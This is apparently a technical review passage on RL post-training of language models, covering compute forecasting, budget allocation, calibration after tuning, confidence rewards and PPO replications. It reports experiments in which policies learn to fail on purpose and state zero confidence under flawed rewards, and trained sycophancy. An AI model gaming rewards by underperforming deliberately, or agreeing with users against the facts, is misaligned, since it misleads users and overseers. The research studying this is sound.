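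Verifiable rewards are a useful check because the grader is nearly always right. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned chess from human games, then trained with reinforcement learning on puzzles with one correct line of play. Models trained on more games improved faster per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and among models trained on the same number of games, larger ones improved slightly faster. This advantage shrank on easy puzzles that the stronger models had nearly mastered, as one would expect when there is little room left to improve.

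So stronger policies don't necessarily gain less from reinforcement learning. Chess models are very different from a 200-billion-parameter assistant, but the chess results make it more likely that the decline came from the reward data, the tests or the training settings than from reinforcement learning itself. Hou and colleagues used the same training strategy for every policy size, and it may have suited the 9-billion-parameter policy best. Settling the question would require repeating their comparison on the same problems with an exact checker, and then with reward data that grows with the policy.

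### Predicting a long run from a short one

A developer who can't afford a full run wants to know what it would achieve. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to work out how to predict this for maths problems with verifiable rewards. They measured the pass rate, the share of a policy's answers that are correct, on 1,000 held-out problems and fitted it to a curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

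Here $C$ is the compute spent so far and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. The ceiling $A$ is the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. The midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain, and the exponent $B$ sets how steeply the pass rate climbs. The curve is sigmoid (S-shaped) when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Two hypothetical methods both start at 0.20 and have an exponent of 1. The fast method has a ceiling of 0.55 and a midpoint of 1,000 units of compute. The slow method has a ceiling of 0.65 and a midpoint of 4,000.

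| Compute | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.375 | 0.290 |
| 2,000 | 0.433 | 0.350 |
| 4,000 | 0.480 | 0.425 |
| 9,500 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| 16,000 | 0.529 | 0.560 |
| 64,000 | 0.545 | 0.624 |

A laboratory that stops at 1,000 or 4,000 units of compute would pick the fast method, because the slow method doesn't catch up until 9,500. But the slow method is already improving faster between 2,000 and 4,000 units, where it gains 0.075 and the fast method gains 0.047. A fitted curve can therefore show that the slow method will overtake the fast one while it is still behind.

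Khatri and colleagues observed such crossings. Small batches of prompts did better early on, but large batches overtook them later. Raising the policy's output limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The loss function and the numerical precision of the final layer were among the tested changes that affected the ceiling most. Computing that layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces the mismatch between the generation and training software, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in their baseline. Once they had combined their preferred choices, removing any one mostly lowered efficiency and left the ceiling about the same. The ceiling therefore depends on the whole recipe, and a change that raises it in one recipe may do little in another.

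To test the forecasts, the team usually fitted the curve to the first half of a run and then let the run continue. Their largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter policy, and the curve fitted to its first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so a smaller difference in ceiling between two methods is little evidence that one is better.

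The forecasts still take a lot of compute. The team left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of each run, where the fit is unstable, and its preliminary comparisons took 3,500 to 4,000 hours each. The released Indic model's entire reinforcement learning run took 763 hours, so it would have ended before the fitting began.

In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) tested the same recipe with little compute, using it as a baseline for a 0.5-billion-parameter model on combinatorics and probability problems. It scored 19.1% on one benchmark, where their version of GRPO scored 16.7%, but 4.0% against 5.1% on another, and the two were about level on a third. These results give a small laboratory no good reason to adopt the recipe. However, the model was extremely weak, so its ability may have been as much of a problem as the length of the run.

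### How far the forecasts hold

The sigmoid predicts later training reliably only when it is fitted to a run long enough to show where the curve bends. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model once on maths alone and once on maths with some coding problems. Both a sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute fitted the first 200 steps of each run almost perfectly. When they continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the maths run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

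Choosing the wrong one of the two can produce a bad forecast. The slow method in the table gains 0.075 when its compute doubles from 2,000 to 4,000 units. A straight line that adds the same gain with every doubling predicts 0.725 at 64,000 units, which is above the method's ceiling of 0.65. The true figure is 0.624. Shen and colleagues had the same problem in chess, where only their 20-million-parameter model had run long enough for them to estimate a ceiling.

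Forecasts were also worse for skills that the training didn't target. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to problems held out from the training set, whereas Cheng and colleagues used separate benchmarks. The predictions from Cheng's team were reliable for maths but erratic for coding and planning, even in the run that included coding problems.

All of this work uses verifiable rewards. A sigmoid with these settings never falls, so it can't describe over-optimisation against a learned reward, where true quality peaks and then declines. A developer could fit the first half of a preference run perfectly, predict further gains and miss the peak. Fitting the reward model's own score would be worse, because the forecast might be accurate for that score but not for true quality. A fair test of the curve on learned rewards would need new human comparisons throughout a long run, and none of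 these studies includes them.

Even in maths, the pass rate doesn't show how many problems a model can solve if it tries repeatedly. Cheng and colleagues also measured the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. On most of the maths benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered this share. Both measures rose on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the starting model almost never solved. Single-attempt accuracy went from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts went from 34% to 51%.

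One reason is that the policy uses fewer strategies after training. In 16 answers to the same question, the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the starting model's 16 answers, but the starting model may just use those strategies too rarely for them to appear in so few samples. Compute spent on reinforcement learning therefore helps a user who wants one good answer more than a system that generates hundreds and checks them all.

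### Dividing a fixed budget

Shen and colleagues used their chess models to study what share of total compute should go to reinforcement learning. They pretrained models to different points, ran reinforcement learning from each and compared the results at each level of total compute. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. Reinforcement learning after little pretraining is a poor use of compute because a weak policy rarely finds a complete solution and so rarely earns a reward.

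From these runs they fitted a formula for the score after reinforcement learning:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

$L$ is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the pretrained model predicts the next token. $f(L)$ is the expected score at a reference amount of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$. The slope $g$ is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. It depends on the number of parameters $N$ and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens $T$. If $g$ were 0.06, raising the compute a hundredfold would add 0.12 to the expected score.

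According to the formula, the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. These shares are far above DeepSeek's 3.75%, but they don't show that DeepSeek spent too little, because the chess models had only one narrow skill to learn and the best share could be quite different for a model that must do many different tasks. Shen and colleagues also tested their approach on maths with a 1-billion-parameter language model. Lower pretraining loss again predicted better scores after reinforcement learning, and longer pretraining went with faster improvement, but they didn't estimate a best share.

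A developer has to divide its reinforcement learning compute budget between generating answers, scoring them and updating the policy. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) studied this division on maths problems, using Qwen2.5 policies with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The policies were trained with GRPO and LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by updating only a small set of added weights. A 7-billion-parameter policy uses about 2.3 times as much compute per token as a 3-billion-parameter one, so the same budget covers less than half as many tokens.

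For the 3-billion-parameter policy, rule-based rewards did best when about 72% of the compute went to policy updates. With a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, the best share was about 44%. The reward model used part of the budget, so the lower share doesn't mean the policy needed less training. Checking a final answer, by contrast, takes almost no compute. In one stage of the Cantonese project, computing rewards for 150 steps took 0.003 hours.

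These percentages applied to each reward's own score. On two standard maths benchmarks, the settings with the most updates usually did best for every kind of reward, while a separate judge of reasoning quality rated settings with fewer updates higher. The best benchmark scores for the five reward types ranged from 0.698 to 0.714. With 500 test questions, sampling error is about 0.02, so the test can't show which reward worked best. Wilhelm and Kao tested one family of models with few repeats and don't claim a general rule.

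The newest evidence on preference rewards is the creative-writing study by Raychev and colleagues, published in October 2026. In their fit to judges that answer immediately, doubling the policy's size added about 176 Elo points and doubling the judge's size added 136, equivalent on the usual scale to winning about 73% and 69% of comparisons. The fit covers only a handful of combinations, and a model again produced the ratings.

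The ratings don't include compute, but the same rule of thumb as before gives a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the judge reads every pair of stories twice, once in each order, and leaves out the compute used to train the judge.

| Policy | Judge | Billion operations per token written | Best Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 56 | 1488 |
| 4B | 8B | 72 | 1549 |
| 4B | 14B | 96 | 1719 |
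| 8B | 4B | 96 | 1736 |

An 8-billion-parameter policy with a small judge and a 4-billion-parameter policy with a large judge used about the same training compute and reached almost the same rating. The smaller policy would take about half as much compute to run for every user, and the large judge is needed only during training, which is a good reason to put more compute into the judge.

Training the judge also made a large difference. In a separate set of ratings, a 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 961 Elo with a judge of the same size that Raychev and colleagues had trained on story preferences, but at 476 with the same judge before that training. In the table's four settings, the policies reached their best ratings between steps 420 and 460, near the end of the roughly 460 steps that the team rated. The policies may still have been improving, so the study doesn't show how much a longer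 preference run would have helped.

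## What training does to the model's own confidence

Training can raise a model's accuracy and still make its confidence less informative. A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Confidence calibration is separate from reward-score calibration.

### Three ways to measure confidence

Software can compute the policy's confidence directly from its token probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the answer letters. For longer answers, researchers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that length alone doesn't lower the result. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 but a geometric mean of 0.71.

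Someone who sees only a model's text output can ask the model to state its confidence, for example as a percentage. They can also ask the same question ten times and see how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy, one version of this test, groups the answers by meaning, because their wording varies, and then measures how widely they spread across the groups.

These measures can disagree. A model might give an answer a token probability of 0.6 and then write that it is 95% sure. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that users and automated agents normally see only the text, so well-calibrated token probabilities don't help them if the stated confidence is wrong.

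### From GPT-4 to recent models

In the best-known case, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the pretrained model's token probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, but much less well after post-training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) replicated the finding with the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B. In several closed models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, although the results for Llama 2 were mixed. Calibration sometimes depended heavily on whether the model was asked for its answer and confidence together or in two steps.

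Developers have mostly stopped publishing this comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. Newer evidence therefore comes from open models. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five base models and their instruction-tuned versions on about 22,000 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities and counted an error as confident if that mean was at least 0.95.

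| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned | Confident errors, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 |

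Expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 24 to 36 percentage points in the tuned models. Their accuracy fell by only 8 to 11 points, so most of the increase came from higher confidence.

The chat format also contributes to the increase in confident errors. In a separate test, the base version of Mistral 7B made 63 confident errors. The tuned version made 1,630 in its usual chat format and 864 with the same plain prompts as the base model. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral 7B, two-thirds for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. These results don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the increase. The counts also vary between the two experiments (the base Qwen3 8B made 50 confident errors in one and 92 in the other), so the direction of the effect is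 more reliable than its exact size.

After tuning, repeating the question also stopped helping to tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, semantic entropy identified the right answer 78% of the time for base models but only 51% for tuned models, which is about chance. In 68% of the tuned models' confident errors, the model gave the same invented answer when sampled repeatedly.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, found that Meta's own tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B had decent calibration on multiple-choice questions, so they experimented on four other models that were clearly overconfident. The same Llama model did badly in Huang and colleagues' test, where it had to write out its answers, so a multiple-choice test may miss some overconfidence.

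Training stages other than preference training can also affect a model's confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on long maths solutions written by a stronger model. In 59% of comparisons between a problem the original model would solve and one it would fail, its confidence before reasoning was higher for the problem it would solve. After fine-tuning, the figure was 53%.

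### Three proposed causes

One possible cause is that reward models give higher scores to confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line to identical answers stating either high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) or low confidence (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence versions higher, even for answers that people had rejected.

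To test whether this bias matters in training, the team fine-tuned the reward model to score good answers higher when they came with high confidence and bad answers higher when they came with low confidence. They then ran PPO with the original and corrected reward models on the same prompts. When Llama 3 8B answered without reasoning first, training with the corrected reward model gave a lower ECE on all six test sets, including 0.12 instead of 0.22 on a test of everyday knowledge. Only the reward model differed, so this is good evidence that its bias affects the trained model's stated confidence.

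PPO doesn't always raise ECE. With the unmodified reward model and ordinary prompts, it lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE in nine of 12 comparisons with the starting model. On grade-school maths with written reasoning, for example, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence is the sum of ECE and accuracy. That would have been about 98% before PPO and nearly 100% after, so the drop in ECE would have come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence.

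A second explanation is that preference training concentrates probability on favoured answers, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the starting policy gives both the same probability. A perfectly calibrated reward model would score A about 0.85 higher. The ideal policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.85/\beta}$. At $\beta=1$, when it chose either answer, it would choose A 70% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds become about 4,800 to 1, so it would almost never choose B. A calibrated reward model can therefore still produce a policy that is far more certain than people are. Xiao and colleagues think this concentration carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the policy puts nearly all its probability on one letter, right or wrong.

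Huang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by changing DPO. Their version stops rewarding a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers once the gap reaches a cap. The cap is at most 3.8, which corresponds to a 98% chance that the chosen answer wins, and it is lower when the reference model is uncertain. After eight passes over the data, Mistral 7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it, which supports the explanation for DPO on that model. Qwen3 8B showed no runaway growth under ordinary DPO, and the cap made little difference to it.

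The third proposed cause is scoring that never rewards abstention. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing can only help. They suggest choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ for each wrong answer. At $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3, so a model with a 0.6 chance of being right would average $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ by answering and does better to abstain and get zero. At $t=0.5$ the penalty is 1 and the same model would average 0.2, so it does better to answer.

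In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the same models on the same questions with different rewards. Models rewarded only for correctness ended up more overconfident than models whose rewards also scored confidence. This shows that the reward affects calibration, but not that correctness rewards create overconfidence, since the models may already have been overconfident before this training. The experiment also provides little evidence about training with learned rewards.

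### Temperature scaling and further fine-tuning

Temperature scaling is the easiest correction. The software divides a model's raw scores by a number $T$, chosen on questions with known answers, before converting them into probabilities. If four options have scores of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the first gets a probability of 87% without scaling and 60% with $T=2$. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does too. As with rescaling a reward model's gaps, one number can't correct errors that differ between subjects. Temperature scaling also doesn't change the confidence a model states in words.

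Xiao and colleagues compared it with calibration-aware fine-tuning, which in its simplest form trains the finished model on the correct answer letters for 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested both methods on 2,000 similar questions and a separate science benchmark. The table shows ECE.

| Model | Similar questions: original | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | Science questions: original | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
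|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning beat temperature scaling for every model on similar questions, but on the science benchmark temperature scaling matched or beat fine-tuning for two of the four models. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy slightly and left chat quality about the same. A stronger version that also trained on the text of the questions raised Tülu's accuracy on similar questions from 62% to 83%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.090. All these tests were multiple choice, so they don't show whether the correction helps when a model writes a paragraph.

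*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) covers more kinds of task. It compares supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO on the same data, starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model already trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average ECE of 0.034. The model trained on its own correct solutions for tasks that required written answers, which may be one reason the result differs from the harm caused by training on a stronger model's solutions. GRPO narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy mainly by raising accuracy, and DPO showed a similar pattern.

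Corrections that leave the model unchanged removed far fewer confident errors. When Huang and colleagues tested several on Llama 3 8B, voting over ten answers removed 6.8% of confident errors, and the best method, which compares predictions from different layers of the network, removed 8.3%. Telling the model to express uncertainty removed 5.6% but preserved only 65% of its correct answers.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

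A developer can also ask the policy for a confidence number during reinforcement learning and include it in the reward. RLCR, introduced by Damani and colleagues, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that result and the stated confidence $c$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-p(1-c)^2-(1-p)c^2 = p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

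The expected reward is highest when the policy's stated confidence, $c$, equals its chance of being right, $p$. If that chance is 0.6, the policy expects a reward of 0.36 for stating 0.6 and 0.20 for claiming certainty. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. When $c=p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the policy also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

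An absolute-error penalty looks similar but gives the opposite incentive. Its expected cost is

$$p(1-c)+(1-p)c = p+(1-2p)c,$$

which is a straight line in $c$. When $p=0.6$, stating 0.6 costs 0.48 and stating 1.0 costs only 0.40. The policy does best by claiming certainty whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and by stating zero whenever it is more likely wrong.

Even a proper scoring rule can teach the policy to answer wrongly on purpose. If the reward is only the squared-error penalty, a wrong answer given with zero confidence earns the highest possible reward, 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. The table gives the expected reward for a question that the policy has a 0.6 chance of getting right if it tries.

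| Reward | Tries, states 0.6 | Tries, states 1.0 | Fails on purpose, states 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error (RLCR) | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.07 | −∞ | 0 |
| Squared-error penalty alone | −0.24 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Correctness minus absolute error | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 |

When confidence is scored by twice the squared error, trying a question is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 0.5. With the logarithmic score (the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to what happened), the threshold is about 0.65. Policies should therefore give up on hard questions first. Tan and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, using questions about a set of passages from which they had removed two at random.

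| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared-error penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of the trained policies wrote "Unknown" and stated zero confidence. On a different maths dataset, doubling the squared error barely changed accuracy, so a flawed reward doesn't always cause visible damage. But one reward that met all of Tan and colleagues' conditions still lowered accuracy on the easy part of another maths dataset from 53% to 33%.

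RLCR produced well-calibrated confidence on the first of these maths datasets, where training for correctness alone left the model overconfident. The team also proved that their safe rewards are closely related to Kalai and colleagues' scoring. Averaging that score over all thresholds, with weight $2(1-t)$ on threshold $t$, gives exactly the RLCR reward.

These methods require knowing whether an answer is correct, which limits them mostly to tasks with verifiable rewards. Leng and colleagues offer a substitute that works with learned rewards. They remove the stated confidence $s$ from the answer, give what remains a score $r$, and add $2(r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$ to that score, where $\bar r$ is a running average. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 gains 0.4 if it scores 0.5 above average and loses 0.4 if it scores 0.5 below. On the everyday-knowledge test, ECE fell from 0.17 with ordinary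 PPO to 0.05 with this adjustment. The adjustment is linear in $s$, so in theory it favours extreme confidence, as absolute error does. It may have helped anyway because the model had been claiming high confidence almost everywhere, and the adjustment rewarded lower confidence on weak answers.

### The penalty proposed in the sycophancy paper

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, proposes but does not test adding a calibration penalty to the RLHF reward. The penalty is the absolute difference between the probability the model assigns to its chosen option and 1 if that option is right or 0 if it is wrong. As Sahoo observes, the penalty is smallest when confidence matches the outcome, but the policy doesn't know the outcome in advance. If its chance of being right is 0.6, its expected penalty is 0.48 when it reports 0.6 and 0.40 when it reports 1, so the penalty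 would encourage the overconfidence it is meant to prevent. Squaring the difference would fix the incentive.

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had made sycophancy a practical concern. To test whether rewarding sycophancy damages calibration, Sahoo trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The policy earned 1 for agreeing, lost 1 for disagreeing and got 0.2 for anything else, plus a bonus of up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely".

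On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 before training, 0.103 after sycophancy training and 0.099 after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. The increase from 0.097 to 0.103 was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), and Sahoo estimates that detecting an effect this small would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions. The starting model also corrected the user in two of three trial prompts, which suggests it had already been instruction-tuned. The experiment therefore can't show what the first round of post-training does.

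Sahoo also applied a more flexible method related to temperature scaling to all three models. The sycophantic model's ECE fell to 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the ordinary fine-tuned model. Sahoo interprets this gap as a sign of lasting damage, but the untouched starting model ended at 0.060, worse than either. The results are compatible with a small harmful effect or none.

### Larger models and longer training

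The best comparison of model sizes is between Qwen3 8B and 14B in Huang and colleagues' data. The larger tuned model had a slightly lower ECE (0.371 against 0.400) but made more confident errors (2,061 against 1,768). Mistral Nemo 12B did better than Mistral 7B on both measures, but they aren't two sizes of the same model. The results for GPT-4 and Llama 2 show that size alone didn't prevent the problem in 2023. Tan and colleagues' reward experiments used models of only 2 to 4 billion parameters, so how well these rewards work on much larger models is unknown.

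Calibration got steadily worse with longer training in the one experiment that tracked it, in which Huang and colleagues continued DPO on Mistral 7B for ten passes over the data.

| Passes | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with capped gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 0.324 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 0.354 | 0.298 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 0.410 | 0.363 |

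Ordinary DPO's ECE rose by 13 points, and falling accuracy accounts for at most 5 of them. With the cap, accuracy stayed near 47.6% but ECE still rose by 8 points, so something other than ever-wider gaps must also raise confidence. Ten passes over fixed pairs is a stress test, and a long PPO run on newly written answers might behave differently. To find out, a developer would have to train several sizes of one model against the same reward model and measure token probabilities, stated confidence and repeated answers at regular intervals.

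## Small replications of the published gains

A replication can reproduce the exact number in a paper, the direction of an effect, or its trend with scale. Suppose a developer reports that PPO raised a win rate by 10 points with a 1-billion-parameter model and by 20 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. A laboratory that trains its own 1-billion-parameter model and gains 4 points has reproduced the direction but not the number. It would need to train a model of a second size to test the trend. Exact numbers rarely carry over, because they depend on the starting model, the test prompts and the judge.

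### OpenAI's summarisation results with open models

Huang and colleagues produced the most thorough open replication of preference training by rebuilding OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project with Pythia, a family of open models. They chose summarisation because short texts are quick to train on and easier to judge than general answers. They trained policies and reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with four random seeds (starting values for the random choices made during training).

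Supervised fine-tuning made one pass over 116,722 Reddit posts with human-written summaries. The reward models were trained for one pass over 92,858 preference pairs. PPO then trained on a million new summaries, or about eight and a half passes over the posts. OpenAI had searched for the best learning rate at each stage, but Huang and colleagues used $3\times10^{-6}$ throughout so that others could repeat the work without a search.

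| Reward model | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Reddit summaries | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy on news summaries | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | About 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

Accuracy on Reddit summaries rose by 4.1 and then 2.0 points, while the standard deviation across seeds was only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the trend is real for these models. Three sizes are too few to show where it ends. Accuracy on news articles was almost the same, even though the reward models had never trained on them.

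Win rates also rose with model size. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter policies also beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model, but they are at least twice its size, so the result doesn't show that the new pipeline is as good as OpenAI's at equal size. The replication reproduced the direction of the published gains and their trend with size, but it can't confirm win rates judged by people because it used GPT-3.5 as the judge.

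PPO still won when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length. Without that comparison, length might have explained the win rates, because PPO's summaries were generally longer than those of the SFT models and GPT-3.5 tended to choose longer ones.

Two of the four 1-billion-parameter PPO runs failed. Their KL divergence from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85, which at $\beta=0.05$ means penalties of 2.5 and 4.25 points of reward. Both runs gained reward even with the penalty subtracted, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. One policy had learned to write without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". A lab that ran only one seed at this size would have had an even chance of a failed run, and might have concluded that PPO doesn't work.

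The small reward model is a likely cause of the poor results. It matched human labels 63% of the time but agreed with GPT-3.5, the judge, less often than chance, so PPO was partly training the policy to write responses that GPT-3.5 would rate lower. Human judges might have rated the other 1-billion-parameter policies higher, though probably not the one whose output had no spaces.

The reward models were also under-calibrated, although they were more accurate when the score gap was wider. Huang and colleagues suspect the cause is the varied validation data, which contains 241 pairings of the systems that wrote the summaries, compared with 47 in the training data. The smallest reward model's accuracy ranged from 51% on one batch of labels to 77% on another.

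### Details that can decide a PPO run

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 implementation details. Four of them could each spoil a run without causing an error message:

- **End-of-text handling.** Training programs add filler tokens to make the examples in a batch equally long, and ignore these tokens in the loss. Many programs use the end-of-text token as filler. They then ignore the real end of each answer too, and the model never learns to stop. A separate filler token avoids this. During PPO, the penalty for an unfinished summary is a fixed score of −1.
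- **Dropout.** Leaving dropout on adds noise to the KL penalty as well as to PPO's probability ratio.
- **Reward normalisation.** After training the reward model, the developer shifts its scores so that the human-written summaries average zero.
- **Value network initialisation.** The value network starts as a copy of the reward model. A network with random weights would begin with meaningless predictions, and the first policy updates would depend on them.

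Huang and colleagues recommend all four but tested none of them separately, so their replication doesn't show how much each one contributes. The argument for each is sensible and partly backed by earlier work.

Normalisation determines how harsh the −1 for an unfinished summary is, though it doesn't change the gaps between finished summaries' scores. Without the shift, if human-written summaries averaged −5, a policy could gain about 4 points by never finishing. Even after normalisation, −1 isn't always a penalty. In one published example, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave a finished SFT summary −3.4.

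Huang and colleagues switched only one detail on and off, reward whitening, which divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Whitening lowered the win rate but also made the summaries shorter, and at equal lengths the policies did about equally well with and without it.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested three other details, adding them one after another. One was advantage normalisation, which rescales the advantages in a batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The others were a batch size larger than the original 64 and a reference model that slowly follows the policy instead of staying frozen. The dialogue column gives the score from a reward model used only for evaluation. The coding columns give the share of problems solved within five attempts and within 1,000.

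| | Dialogue | Introductory coding | Contest coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

Basic PPO provided nearly all of the gain on dialogue but made the model much worse on coding, where the three changes turned the loss into a gain. A small laboratory that tested only dialogue would have dismissed the changes as unimportant. However, the coding policy was also larger, with 34 billion parameters against 7 billion for dialogue, and its rewards came from software tests, so any of these differences could explain why the changes mattered more on coding.

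### PPO against DPO

A small laboratory that chooses DPO because it is cheaper and easier to run than PPO may give up some quality. Xu and colleagues found a modest advantage for PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties.

A small invented case shows one way DPO can go wrong. The reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes answer C. The only preference pair says that A is better than B. If the trained policy gives A probability $a$ and B probability $b$, the DPO loss is

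$$\log\!\left(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\right),$$

which reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$. A policy that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has a perfect loss, although nobody ever said that C was any good. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out, because the reference model gives C no probability at all.

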